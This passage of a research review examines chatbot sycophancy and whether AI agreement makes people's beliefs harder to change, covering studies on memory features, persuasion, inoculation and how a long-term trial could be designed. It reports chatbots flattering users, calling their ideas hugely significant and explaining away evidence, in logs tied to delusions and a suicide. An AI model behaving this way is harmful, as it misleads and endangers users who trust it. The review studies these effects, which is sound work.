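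The last survey came at the end of the three weeks, so the study can't show whether any of these changes lasted once people stopped using the chatbot. It also left out the memory features that many chatbots now have.

### Chatbots that remember the user

Memory could make chatbots more agreeable, which would increase the effects of repeated use. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 US students to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics such as coursework, recipes and budgeting.

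The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models received each dilemma alone, with a student's full chat history, or with a short profile of the student that an AI had written from that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done something wrong.

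| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

*Changes in percentage points, estimated by Jain and colleagues.*

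For three of the models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the full history it was based on. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have led the models to side with the user.

Conversation length alone also made some models more sycophantic. When the researchers replaced the chat history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. Replies may therefore become more sycophantic late in a long chat, whatever the user has revealed about themselves.

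On politics, the information the model had about the user mattered more. The students rated how closely explanations of issues such as immigration and taxes matched their own views. With access to a student's history, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini gave explanations that matched more closely, but only if the model could accurately infer the student's views. In those cases, the ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

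In Zewe's MIT article about the study, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that heavy users may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". The study didn't test this, because it measured what the models wrote and not what the students came to believe. The dilemmas also weren't the students' own. GPT 5.1, the most recent of the five models, showed no significant increase, so the problem isn't inevitable. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

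If memory does increase agreement, the three-week study probably understates how much validation people get from an ordinary chatbot over time. This is less likely for the sycophantic version, which already had instructions to agree. But if that version remembered a user's last five complaints about a sister, it could present the sixth as part of a pattern and build a case against her that it couldn't have made from one conversation.

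### Do people seek out more agreement?

Researchers decide how much agreement people get in experiments, but in everyday use people can go back to the chatbot they like or ask it to be more supportive. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, which suggests that many would seek out agreement. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the chatbots significantly affected their choice.

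*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* seems to point the other way. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the default (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, a difference that was only marginally significant. They had some reason to answer honestly, because the researchers acted on some participants' choices.

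These results are compatible because Ibrahim and colleagues offered alternatives that gave people little or no validation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot already mostly argued for the user's side. People may want a moderate amount of agreement and gain nothing from more. They may also want more reassurance about a troubled friendship than about how to split savings between stocks and a bank account.

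Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people before each decision whether they would rather use a chatbot for that decision or save it for a later one. People wanted help more often when a task had a correct answer, and less often when it involved a moral question. They were no more likely to seek advice on the tasks where it polarised them more. In real life, though, many people do ask chatbots for relationship advice, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude where sycophancy was most common on that topic.

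The average result of a randomized experiment could be misleading because people choose whether to use an agreeing chatbot in everyday life. Suppose validation makes half of people 6 points more certain and has no effect on the other half. An experiment that assigns chatbots at random would find an average rise of 3 points. If only the first half kept using an agreeing chatbot at home, the average rise among actual users would be 6. The effect among actual users could also be smaller than the experiment's average, if the people who most enjoy agreement were already too certain to become more so.

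### What the most extreme cases can show

Some people have used chatbots far more than anyone in these experiments and come to believe very strange things. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

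That averages more than 20,000 messages per person. Someone who used every available turn in the three-week study's 12 sessions would have exchanged about 480 messages, counting the chatbot's replies. The study therefore can't rule out effects that appear only with very heavy use.

In about half of the logs, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a conscious version of a character. Some participants lost weeks to their delusions, which seriously damaged their relationships and careers, and one died by suicide.

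The researchers used another language model to label the messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted summarising what the user had just said as a sign of sycophancy, and good listeners do that too. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 3.6% they claimed that other people admired or would admire the user. Sometimes they also explained away evidence against the user's beliefs.

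The rest of a conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was conscious. Claims of great significance were also associated with longer conversations. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have prompted such replies from the chatbot.

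The logs show that heavy sycophancy and delusional beliefs occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses for the users and often lacked their full chatbot histories, so they can't tell how many would have developed delusions anyway. Nobody asked the users at regular intervals how certain they were, so the logs can't show whether certainty rose steadily or jumped after a particular exchange. The logs also can't show how common such cases are, because the participants came forward saying they had been harmed.

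The simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that sycophancy could produce such a spiral, but we can't confirm from the logs that it did. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison with people who chatted just as much without developing delusions. If those people's chatbots were equally sycophantic, some other difference in the users or their circumstances would have to explain why only some of them spiralled.

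## Does validation make people harder to argue out of a belief?

Suppose a father thinks homework does nothing for young children, and a chatbot agrees with him several times over a month. Then his daughter's teacher shows him evidence that homework helps. The validation might make him more likely to reject it, or it might make him easier to persuade because he has never had to defend his belief.

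No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot validate people's views and then measured how well those views withstood a counterargument, so whether AI validation makes people harder to persuade is untested. Older persuasion research gives reasons to expect either result.

### Certain people are usually harder to persuade

The chats may have made the father both clearer about what he believed and more certain that it was correct. Petrocelli and colleagues found that each of these makes people more resistant to persuasion, so the added clarity could make his belief harder to change even if the chatbot hadn't agreed with him.

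*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* suggests several ways certainty could have this effect. The father may want more evidence before he changes his mind, so that one good study is no longer enough. He may look harder for flaws in the teacher's study and object that it took place in another country, which he would have overlooked in a study that supported him. Or he may barely read it because he feels he already knows enough.

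Asking for his opinion wouldn't show which of these explanations is right, but other questions could. If he barely read the study, he won't be able to describe it. If he hunted for flaws, he may remember it in detail. If he just wants more evidence, a second or third study should eventually change his mind.

Confidence can also expose people to arguments that change their minds. The review cites research by the psychologists Albarracín and Mitchell, who found that people who felt able to defend their views were less inclined to avoid opposing arguments and changed their minds more as a result. An experiment that shows everyone a counterargument would miss this effect because participants don't choose whether to read it.

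According to the review, people who struggle to resist an argument can also become less certain of their opinion even if they don't give it up. The father might tell the teacher that she is wrong but go home with doubts because he couldn't think of a good reply.

### Certainty can weaken a mixed attitude

In three experiments reported in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) found that greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion but made ambivalent attitudes less resistant. They explain this with the amplification hypothesis, which holds that certainty strengthens whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. Ambivalent attitudes tend to give way to persuasion, so they give way more easily when people are sure of them.

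Suppose a nurse is thinking of leaving her hospital for a better-paid clinic but would miss her colleagues. If a chatbot tells her that it makes sense to feel torn, she may become surer that both sides have a point. When a friend then argues that she should leave, she already accepts part of the argument, that there are good reasons to go.

Validation is therefore more likely to cause resistance in people who come to a chatbot with a one-sided view or get one from it. This is another reason one-sided evidence may matter more than approval. Telling the nurse "You're right" can make her surer of what she feels, but it gives her no reason to stop feeling the opposite as well.

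### Supporting arguments alone gave little protection

The case that validated beliefs are fragile comes from McGuire's research on truisms, which are beliefs that people hold strongly but have never had to defend. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested whether reading about a truism beforehand helps people withstand an attack on it.

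In the study, 168 students at the University of Illinois read passages of about 600 words on four health beliefs, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A supporting passage gave two arguments for the belief, for example that check-ups catch illnesses early. A refuting passage mentioned two objections, for example that so many check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and explained why they were wrong. An attacking passage argued against the belief, using either the objections the student had already seen refuted or two new ones.

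The students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking, and they underlined the most important clause in each paragraph. At the end, they rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The table shows the results when the supporting or refuting passages came before the attack.

| What students read first | Belief with no attack | Belief after an attack with objections already refuted | Belief after an attack with new objections |
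| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | No increase | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

*Averages from McGuire. Higher scores mean stronger belief.*

When no attack followed, supporting arguments strengthened belief the most. After an attack, however, students who had read them scored only 0.60 points higher than students who had read nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant. McGuire concluded that how much a message strengthens a belief is a poor guide to how well it protects that belief. If the same is true of chatbots, researchers can't reliably predict how someone will respond to an objection from a rise in certainty at the end of a chat.

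Reading refuted objections protected students' beliefs almost completely when a later attack repeated those objections, but not at all when it used new ones. Students who had also read supporting arguments held up fairly well against either attack. McGuire compared the refuted objections to a vaccine, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. He thought they showed people that their belief was open to attack, which gave them a reason to take in supporting arguments that would otherwise seem too obvious to consider.

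People may also need time to think of their own support for a belief. In two earlier experiments, seeing objections refuted also protected people against new objections that came two days or a week later.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. It tested the beliefs that antibiotics are beneficial and that investing in education is important. Students read essays supporting the beliefs, essays refuting arguments against them, or nothing. Two to seven days later, they read an attack on each belief. On a 15-point scale like McGuire's, belief fell by 2.40 points among those who had read supporting essays, 2.22 among those who had read nothing, and 1.40 among those who had read refutations.

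The students who had read supporting essays began with slightly stronger beliefs than those who had read nothing (13.38 compared with 13.13), but after the attack the two groups were almost equal (10.97 compared with 10.91). So the essays strengthened beliefs a little, and that gain mostly disappeared after the attack. This doesn't show that supporting arguments made beliefs more fragile, because the beliefs of students who had read them weakened more than those of unprepared students on antibiotics, but less on education.

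### Disputed beliefs may be different

People mostly bring chatbots opinions that others dispute, and truisms may now be rare. When Fransen and colleagues had students rate the original beliefs in a pilot test, no belief reached the average of 13 out of 15 that the researchers required to count it as a truism.

McGuire suspected that supporting arguments would work better for controversial beliefs, because people who know that others disagree have a reason to remember what supports their side. Szybillo and Heslin's *Resistance to Persuasion* (1973) tested several kinds of preparation on a controversial issue in marketing. Supporting arguments made people more resistant, although raising and refuting objections worked better. Quereshi and Strauss's *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (1980) also found evidence of inoculation, in a study where people had to defend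 a disputed belief in a discussion.

One-sided facts from a chatbot might therefore give some protection to an opinion about gun control, since the user already knows that millions of people reject it. A user's account of a quarrel may be more like a truism if only the chatbot has heard it. That could easily happen, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt they had talked enough after sycophantic chats. The user could then abandon that account when the other person explains their side.

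### Chatbots that answer objections in advance

A chatbot that tells the father "You're right, homework just makes young children tired" gives him the equivalent of a supporting passage. It might add that some teachers think homework builds discipline, but that children can learn discipline just as well from chores. If McGuire's results apply, this second reply would make the father harder to persuade, especially if the teacher then brings up discipline, even though it looks more balanced because it mentions the other side.

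The answers to the objections can protect a belief even if they are false. McGuire wrote his passages as propaganda and told the students afterwards not to believe them. A chatbot could protect a false belief in the same way, and users often ask for such answers. Someone preparing for a difficult conversation, for example, may ask what the other person will say and how to respond. In the chat logs of people with delusions, the chatbots sometimes gave such answers by explaining away evidence against the users' beliefs.

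The default chatbot's moderating effect in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that an objection the chatbot leaves unanswered may have a different effect from one it refutes. To predict whether a chatbot will make someone harder to argue out of a belief, researchers would need to record whether it mentions objections and whether it refutes them.

How strong an objection seems may also matter. In Tormala and Petty's experiment, only people who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain. If the father rebuts an objection that seems weak to him, he may learn how to answer it without becoming any surer of his view. If a chatbot called the same objection "the best argument on the other side" before refuting it, he could learn the answer and also become more certain.

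### People who heard agreement and then met disagreement

In one experiment, some participants talked to an agreeing chatbot and then to a person who disagreed, but the study measured how people talked, not how far their opinions moved. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 participants discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot agreed with their arguments, opposed them or gave points for both sides. Participants then discussed the same question for about ten minutes with someone secretly working for the researchers, who disagreed with them using scripted arguments.

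People who had used the agreeing chatbot did not seem more stubborn. They voiced agreement with the human in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. All three groups openly disagreed in only 11 to 14% of exchanges. This is a little surprising, because *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style* links feeling correct to arguing more competitively.

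The participants may simply have picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner. "You make a good point" can be a polite way to begin a rebuttal, so it doesn't show that the speaker has conceded anything. The researchers recorded people's opinions before and after the chatbot conversation but not after the human's challenge, and they didn't measure certainty. The human also moved toward a compromise and kept talking until both sides agreed, so the outcome doesn't show who was harder to persuade.

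The statistics are weak as well. Only the difference between the agreeing and opposing chatbots was significant, so the agreeing chatbot may have had no effect of its own. The test also treated 502 exchanges from only 83 people as independent, which makes the result look more reliable than it is.

The opposing chatbot had a clearer effect on opinions. After talking to it, 59% of people changed their stated position, compared with 31% after the balanced chatbot and 33% after the agreeing one. It had this effect even though people trusted it less than the other two. In the University of Michigan study, by contrast, an AI's disagreement did not significantly lower people's confidence.

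### AI conversations with conspiracy believers

Studying people who believe conspiracy theories can show whether strong conviction and the agreement of others make a belief impossible to change through argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that a short conversation about the evidence can often change such beliefs, although many researchers had assumed it couldn't.

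In the second of their two experiments, 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Some then talked with GPT-5.2, which argued against the theory using evidence that addressed their reasons. Their average rating fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Among people who started above 50, 23% of those who discussed their theory ended up below 50, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed an unrelated topic.

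People who were surer at the start were not noticeably harder to persuade. The ratings measured confidence that a claim was true, so this is some evidence against the prediction that certainty causes resistance. But everyone began at 50 or above, so the study compared fairly confident people with very confident ones and can't show how either group would compare with people who were unsure.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory, which bears more directly on validation. They found no reliable sign that such agreement weakened the AI's effect. Even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed most, the AI lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did.

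Agreement from others therefore didn't make believers immune, but it may have made them more resistant. The 7.3 points are a little over half the average effect of about 13 points. According to the main estimate, the AI's effect was 6.5 points smaller for someone whose friends and family all agreed than for someone with no such support. The 95% interval runs from 18.8 points smaller to 6.0 points larger, so the study can't rule out a large protective effect or a small effect in the opposite direction.

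Friends are also an imperfect stand-in for a chatbot. People choose friends partly for their shared views, and the researchers didn't control who had heard agreement. A friend may have agreed once, years ago, whereas a chatbot can agree in detail minutes before someone hears an objection.

### Had they heard the objections before?

Costello and colleagues asked participants whether they had heard many arguments against their theory and had discussed it with people who disagreed. The answers made no detectable difference to the AI's effect. If untested beliefs were fragile, people who had rarely heard objections should have moved further than people who had heard many.

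This may be because the AI's arguments were new even to people with some experience of debate. The AI tailored its arguments to the reasons each person gave, and in McGuire's experiment, seeing objections refuted did not by itself give people immediate protection against new ones.

How convincing people found earlier objections may matter more than how many they had heard. People who rated past objections as weaker changed their minds less, with the AI's effect shrinking by 3.5 points for each standard deviation. This fits inoculation, since a person who thinks an objection failed is in roughly the position of a student who read a refutation. It would also be a reason to worry about chatbots that raise objections in order to dismiss them.

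The evidence for this difference is thin, though. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but in a Bayesian analysis the data were about equally compatible with a difference and with no difference. The researchers also looked for it only after collecting the data. And some people may dismiss any argument against their views, including the ones they had heard before and the AI's.

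Facts mattered most. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the AI lowered belief by 10.9 points when it argued in the usual way, but by only 3.8 when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Warning people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. If people become more confident because they are given one-sided facts, giving them better facts may be the best way to reduce that confidence.

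People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, by about 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale, although the AI still worked well on people who trusted it little. A chatbot that has gained a user's trust by agreeing could therefore be unusually good at changing their mind, though it might never try.

### Defending a view against an AI, or with its help

Arguing about politics with an AI can soften people's views even when they are defending those views. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 American Democrats and Republicans to argue about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some defended their own position against GPT-5.1, while others argued against their own position and the AI defended it. Small comparison groups wrote essays alone for or against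 their own view.

People who defended their own side against the AI moved toward the other side more than people who wrote an essay for their own side (d = 0.43). They also came to rate their opponents more favourably relative to people who shared their view. A combative debate worked about as well as a cooperative discussion, though the researchers had expected it to harden people's views. Arguing for a belief therefore doesn't necessarily entrench it, at least when someone argues back.

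The comparison with the essays is shaky because only 58 people wrote one. The study shows that people can soften while defending a view, but the participants hadn't talked to a validating chatbot first, so it doesn't show whether people would still soften after weeks of agreement from one.

For people who argued against their own position, the exchange was closer to inoculation, because they came up with objections to what they really believed and an articulate AI answered them. Their views moved less than those of people who defended their own side. They also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective in the moment than people who wrote the same kind of essay alone (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable AI back their real opinion discouraged these participants from reconsidering it.

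This hints that a chatbot can protect a belief by answering objections to it, but nobody then argued against the belief to test this. About 17% of these participants also failed to argue against their own view as instructed. In an exploratory analysis, Zhu and colleagues found that the group's general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose slightly over the next two weeks, which may mean that some people kept thinking about the objections they had written.

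Fourteen days after the first session, 350 people returned for a second. Those who had defended their own side had warmed to their opponents, but the effect had not lasted. However, everyone discussed a new issue this time and rated the people who disagreed with them about that one, so the study couldn't detect whether someone who had softened toward opponents of postal voting still felt that way.

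The effect of a counterargument may also wear off. If it fades as quickly as the AI persuasion on UK policies did, most of it will be gone within a year. The father might accept the teacher's evidence in September, go back to his chatbot in October to complain about the homework, and be as sure as ever by Christmas. Researchers who challenged him once and measured his opinion straight away would count him as persuaded.

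## How could the long-run effect be measured?

To find out whether a chatbot's agreement hardens beliefs, researchers would have to ask people about the same belief repeatedly over months and, at some point, argue against it. Earlier studies have tried most of the parts of such a study separately, so we can work out what a full one might look like and how many people it would need.

### Six groups and what they can show

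Suppose researchers recruit adults who lean for or against banning smartphones in schools but aren't completely sure, then randomly assign each person to one of six groups. Each person has four ten-minute sessions over two weeks. Four groups discuss the ban with a sycophantic, neutral, challenging or default chatbot. A fifth group talks to a chatbot about pets. People in the sixth group have no chatbot and type the reasons for their view into an empty box.

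| Comparison | What it isolates |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophantic and neutral chatbot | The effect of validation |
| Challenging and neutral chatbot | The effect of being challenged |
| Default and neutral chatbot | The effect of whatever validation an ordinary chatbot gives |
| Neutral chatbot and empty box | The effect of getting replies |
| Empty box and chat about pets | Roughly, the effect of putting the opinion into words |

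Everyone discusses the same issue in every session, whereas people in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues could change topics between sessions. The empty box is included because *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* can't show how much of the added certainty came from describing the decision. People in its no-chat condition made their choice without describing it first.

If the neutral chatbot seems slightly approving, comparing it with the sycophantic one will understate the effect of validation. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the empty box avoids this problem, but the measured difference will also include the effects of everything else a chat does, such as supplying new facts.

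### What to ask, and how to make overconfidence costly

Participants answer the same questions before the first session, after the last one, and again one week, one month and six months later. They rate their support for the ban, how clear they are about their opinion and how sure they are that it is correct. They also estimate what percentage of people agree with them, which would show whether validation makes them feel they are in the majority.

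Participants can claim to be certain without consequence, so the study also needs a measure that penalizes exaggeration. *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* (Thaler and Wang, 2026), a registered plan for an experiment on chatbots with memory, uses a kind of bet. Participants state the probability, *p*, that President Trump's approval rating on an issue will rise over the next month. If it rises, they win a bonus of up to $2 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². If it doesn't, they win with probability 1 − *p*².

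This rule gives people the best chance of winning when they report their true confidence. Someone who is 70% sure and reports 70% has a 79% chance of winning, by their own estimate. Reporting 95% would lower that chance to 73%, and reporting 50% would lower it to 75%.

A bet needs a checkable outcome. For the smartphone ban, people could bet on whether a forthcoming trial will find that test scores improve. For a quarrel, they could bet that most strangers on a panel will take their side after reading both accounts. The second bet would measure how people expect others to judge them, which isn't quite the same as how sure they are that they were right.

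Researchers can also test whether people will give up their time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how attached people had become to a chatbot by letting them spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. In a study of quarrels, researchers could record who chooses to spend unpaid time drafting an apology.

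### Telling persistence from resistance

At the one-month survey, a random half of each group reads a strong argument against their own position before answering, while the other half reads an unrelated text of the same length. The table shows what might happen among people who favoured the ban.

| Group and possible result | Certainty after last chat | Certainty a month later | Support, no counterargument | Support after counterargument | Difference in support |
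| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 60 | 60 | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Sycophantic: effect fades | 66 | 60 | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Sycophantic: persistence only | 66 | 65 | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Sycophantic: resistance only | 66 | 60 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Sycophantic: both | 66 | 65 | 70 | 66 | 4 |

*Invented scores from 0 to 100. Certainty a month later is for people who read no counterargument.*

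All four possible results for the sycophantic chatbot look identical at the end of the last chat. A month later, the people who weren't challenged show whether the extra certainty has lasted. To measure resistance, researchers compare the last column across groups. The counterargument lowers support by 12 points after neutral chats. A drop of only 4 points after sycophantic chats would mean that validation had protected the belief, while a drop of 20 would mean that it had made the belief more fragile, as with McGuire's truisms.

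The effect fades completely in only one of these cases. The other three would count as hardening, including the one where people's certainty returns to normal but they still resist the counterargument, perhaps because they remember what the chatbot told them.

The counterargument has to be strong enough to persuade some people in the neutral group, or the study can't show whether validation made others more resistant to it. Researchers should also check the transcripts for cases where the chatbot had already dismissed the same objection, because in McGuire's experiment refuting objections protected beliefs much more than giving supporting arguments did.

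The six-month measurement shows whether any added certainty remains in the unchallenged half and whether people in the challenged half have gone back to their old view.

### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

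2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the standardised effect, 1.96 is the cut-off for statistical significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Asking people to rate their certainty before the chats reduces the number of people the study needs. People who are very certain before the chats tend to be very certain afterwards, and these existing differences make the effect of the chats harder to detect. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the first accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variance in the second. Adjusting for it leaves 36% of the variance, so the study needs only 36% as many people.

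| Effect to detect | *d* | People per group | People per group with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate effect | 0.20 | 392 | 141 |
| 30% of it survives | 0.06 | 4,360 | 1,570 |
| 14% of it survives | 0.028 | 20,000 | 7,200 |

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14% of the AI's persuasive effect remained after about ten months. If the effect of validation fades as much, even a very large study could miss what is left. Baseline ratings may also predict later ratings less well as time passes. If their correlation with the six-month ratings is only 0.6, detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 2,790 people per group instead of 1,570.

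Measuring resistance takes a larger sample than measuring persistence for an effect of the same size. Each group is split in half, and the result is a difference between two differences, so it takes four times as many people. Detecting a protective effect of 0.2 would take about 1,570 people per group without adjusting for the baseline, or 565 with the adjustment.

To have 1,570 people left in each of the six groups after 15% drop out, the researchers would have to recruit about 11,000. If each took part for three hours at $12 an hour, the median rate that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, participants' pay alone would be about $400,000. The researchers could save money by filling the sycophantic and neutral groups first and making the others smaller.

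Existing trials are much smaller. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied how personalised chatbots affect people who seek relationship advice on five consecutive days. Its target was 380 people in each of three groups, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 with at least 90% power after correcting for multiple tests, but it ended up with 992 people in total. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people per group. Either study could detect a moderate effect, but would probably miss one of 0.06.

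### Checking the dose of validation

Telling a chatbot to agree doesn't guarantee that it will, and a neutral chatbot may validate people by accident. Researchers therefore need to measure how much validation each group received. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that could help. A rater reads a conversation and scores eight statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements form three clusters, called factors, and statements in the same cluster tend to get similar scores.

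| Factor | What the statements cover | Sycophantic chatbot | Challenging chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncritical Agreement | Supporting the user's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to win favour | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and the user | 3.93 | 3.51 |

*Average ratings by 291 people, from Rehani and colleagues.*

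Excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement may have different effects. Raters trusted chatbots more when they seemed excited and less when they seemed obsequious, while uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. The raters were judging other people's conversations, though, and flattery may seem less excessive to the person receiving it. If the sycophantic chatbot in a study scores higher on all three traits, researchers can't tell which one changed people's certainty. To study agreement, they should try to make the chatbots seem equally excited.

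Human raters can't read tens of thousands of chats, so Rehani and colleagues also had three language models score 838 conversations. All three clearly separated the sycophantic chats from the challenging ones. But human ratings of excitement differed by only 0.42 points between the two kinds of chat, while GPT-4's differed by 2.16. The models may have given high excitement scores to any chatbot that was agreeable in other ways. Researchers who want to hold enthusiasm constant should therefore have people rate at least a sample of the chats.

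The scale has other limits as a measure of dose. Rehani and colleagues tested it on agreeing and challenging chatbots, so it may be worse at distinguishing an agreeing chatbot from a neutral one. It doesn't account for whether the user deserved the agreement. It would also miss some kinds of one-sided evidence, so researchers should separately count the arguments for and against the user's view.

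A study that tests only one level of sycophancy could also miss the level that influences people most. Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user by using a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal activity along a chosen direction. A preliminary test with 297 people confirmed that stronger settings made the chatbot seem more relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking version, not the strongest one. Heavy flattery might likewise affect certainty less than milder flattery that people don't notice.

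The number of chats is part of the dose too. Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation and were invited back a month later. A relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's desire for AI companionship after four weeks of use, but a single conversation with one had no detectable effect a month later. People weren't randomised between the two trials, so other differences between the participants could have contributed. A study of validation could avoid this by randomly assigning some people to one chat and others to several.

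### What could distort the results

Dropout can create a false effect if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose the challenging chatbot drives away an extra 10% of its users, all of whom dislike contradiction and are one standard deviation (SD) more certain than average. The remaining users will be about 0.11 SD less certain on average, even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind. That is almost twice the surviving effect of 0.06 SD that the study is designed to detect.

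Good follow-up reduces this risk. Akbulut and colleagues sent three reminders for each session and paid a bonus for finishing all five. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, 89% of people completed the four weeks, and about 87% of those who had a single conversation came back a month later. The groups should also have equally demanding tasks. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 15.7% of people in the chatbot groups failed to complete all 12 sessions, while the control group had only two surveys to complete and 10% missed a survey. The study found no significant difference in dropout between conditions.

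Researchers can limit ceiling effects by recruiting people who have room to become more certain, but some of these people will have given an unusually low rating when recruited and will score closer to their normal level next time. This is called regression to the mean. If average certainty is 60 and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, people who first score 40 will average about 44 the next time without any treatment. This 4-point rise is about as large as the sycophantic chatbot's effect on certainty in the gun control experiment. Comparing randomised groups solves the problem because regression to the mean should raise their average scores equally. Researchers can also use one rating to recruit people and a later one as the baseline.

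People who guess the purpose of the study may give the answers they think the researchers want. Researchers can make the purpose less obvious by adding questions about other issues and making the follow-up surveys look like unrelated studies. They can also ask at the end what people thought the study was about. The bet also helps, because people who exaggerate their certainty to please the researchers reduce their own chance of winning.

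Researchers normally have to explain any deception afterwards, but participants who learn that a chatbot was told to agree with them may discount everything it said. The full explanation therefore has to wait until after the last survey. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone at the end, including people who had dropped out, and let them ask for their data to be deleted. But that study lasted five days, and leaving people misled for six months is harder to justify. Choosing a topic like a school smartphone ban rather than someone's marriage makes the study safer, and participants can agree in advance that some details will be withheld. A pilot can also reveal unexpected harms. Akbulut and colleagues noticed during theirs that the chatbot was intensifying emotional conversations, so they changed its instructions.

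The chatbot itself may change during the study. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a project that sends chatbots the same questions every week. In September 2025, the project recorded an apparent rise in how often GPT-5 refused to answer prompts about abortion. The rise disappeared a week later. If half the participants in a study had discussed abortion with GPT-5 that week, they might have been refused more often than the rest.

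Researchers can keep the chatbot from changing during the study by using a fixed version of a commercial model, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, or by running a downloadable one themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did. They should also start people from every group on the same days, so that any change affects all groups alike. However, a frozen "default" chatbot may no longer resemble what the public uses by the time the results come out. Participants will probably also talk to their own chatbots between surveys, which researchers can ask about but can't easily prevent.

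### When a company changes its chatbot

Companies sometimes change how agreeable their chatbots are for reasons unrelated to any one user. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment and compare the people it affected with similar people it didn't.

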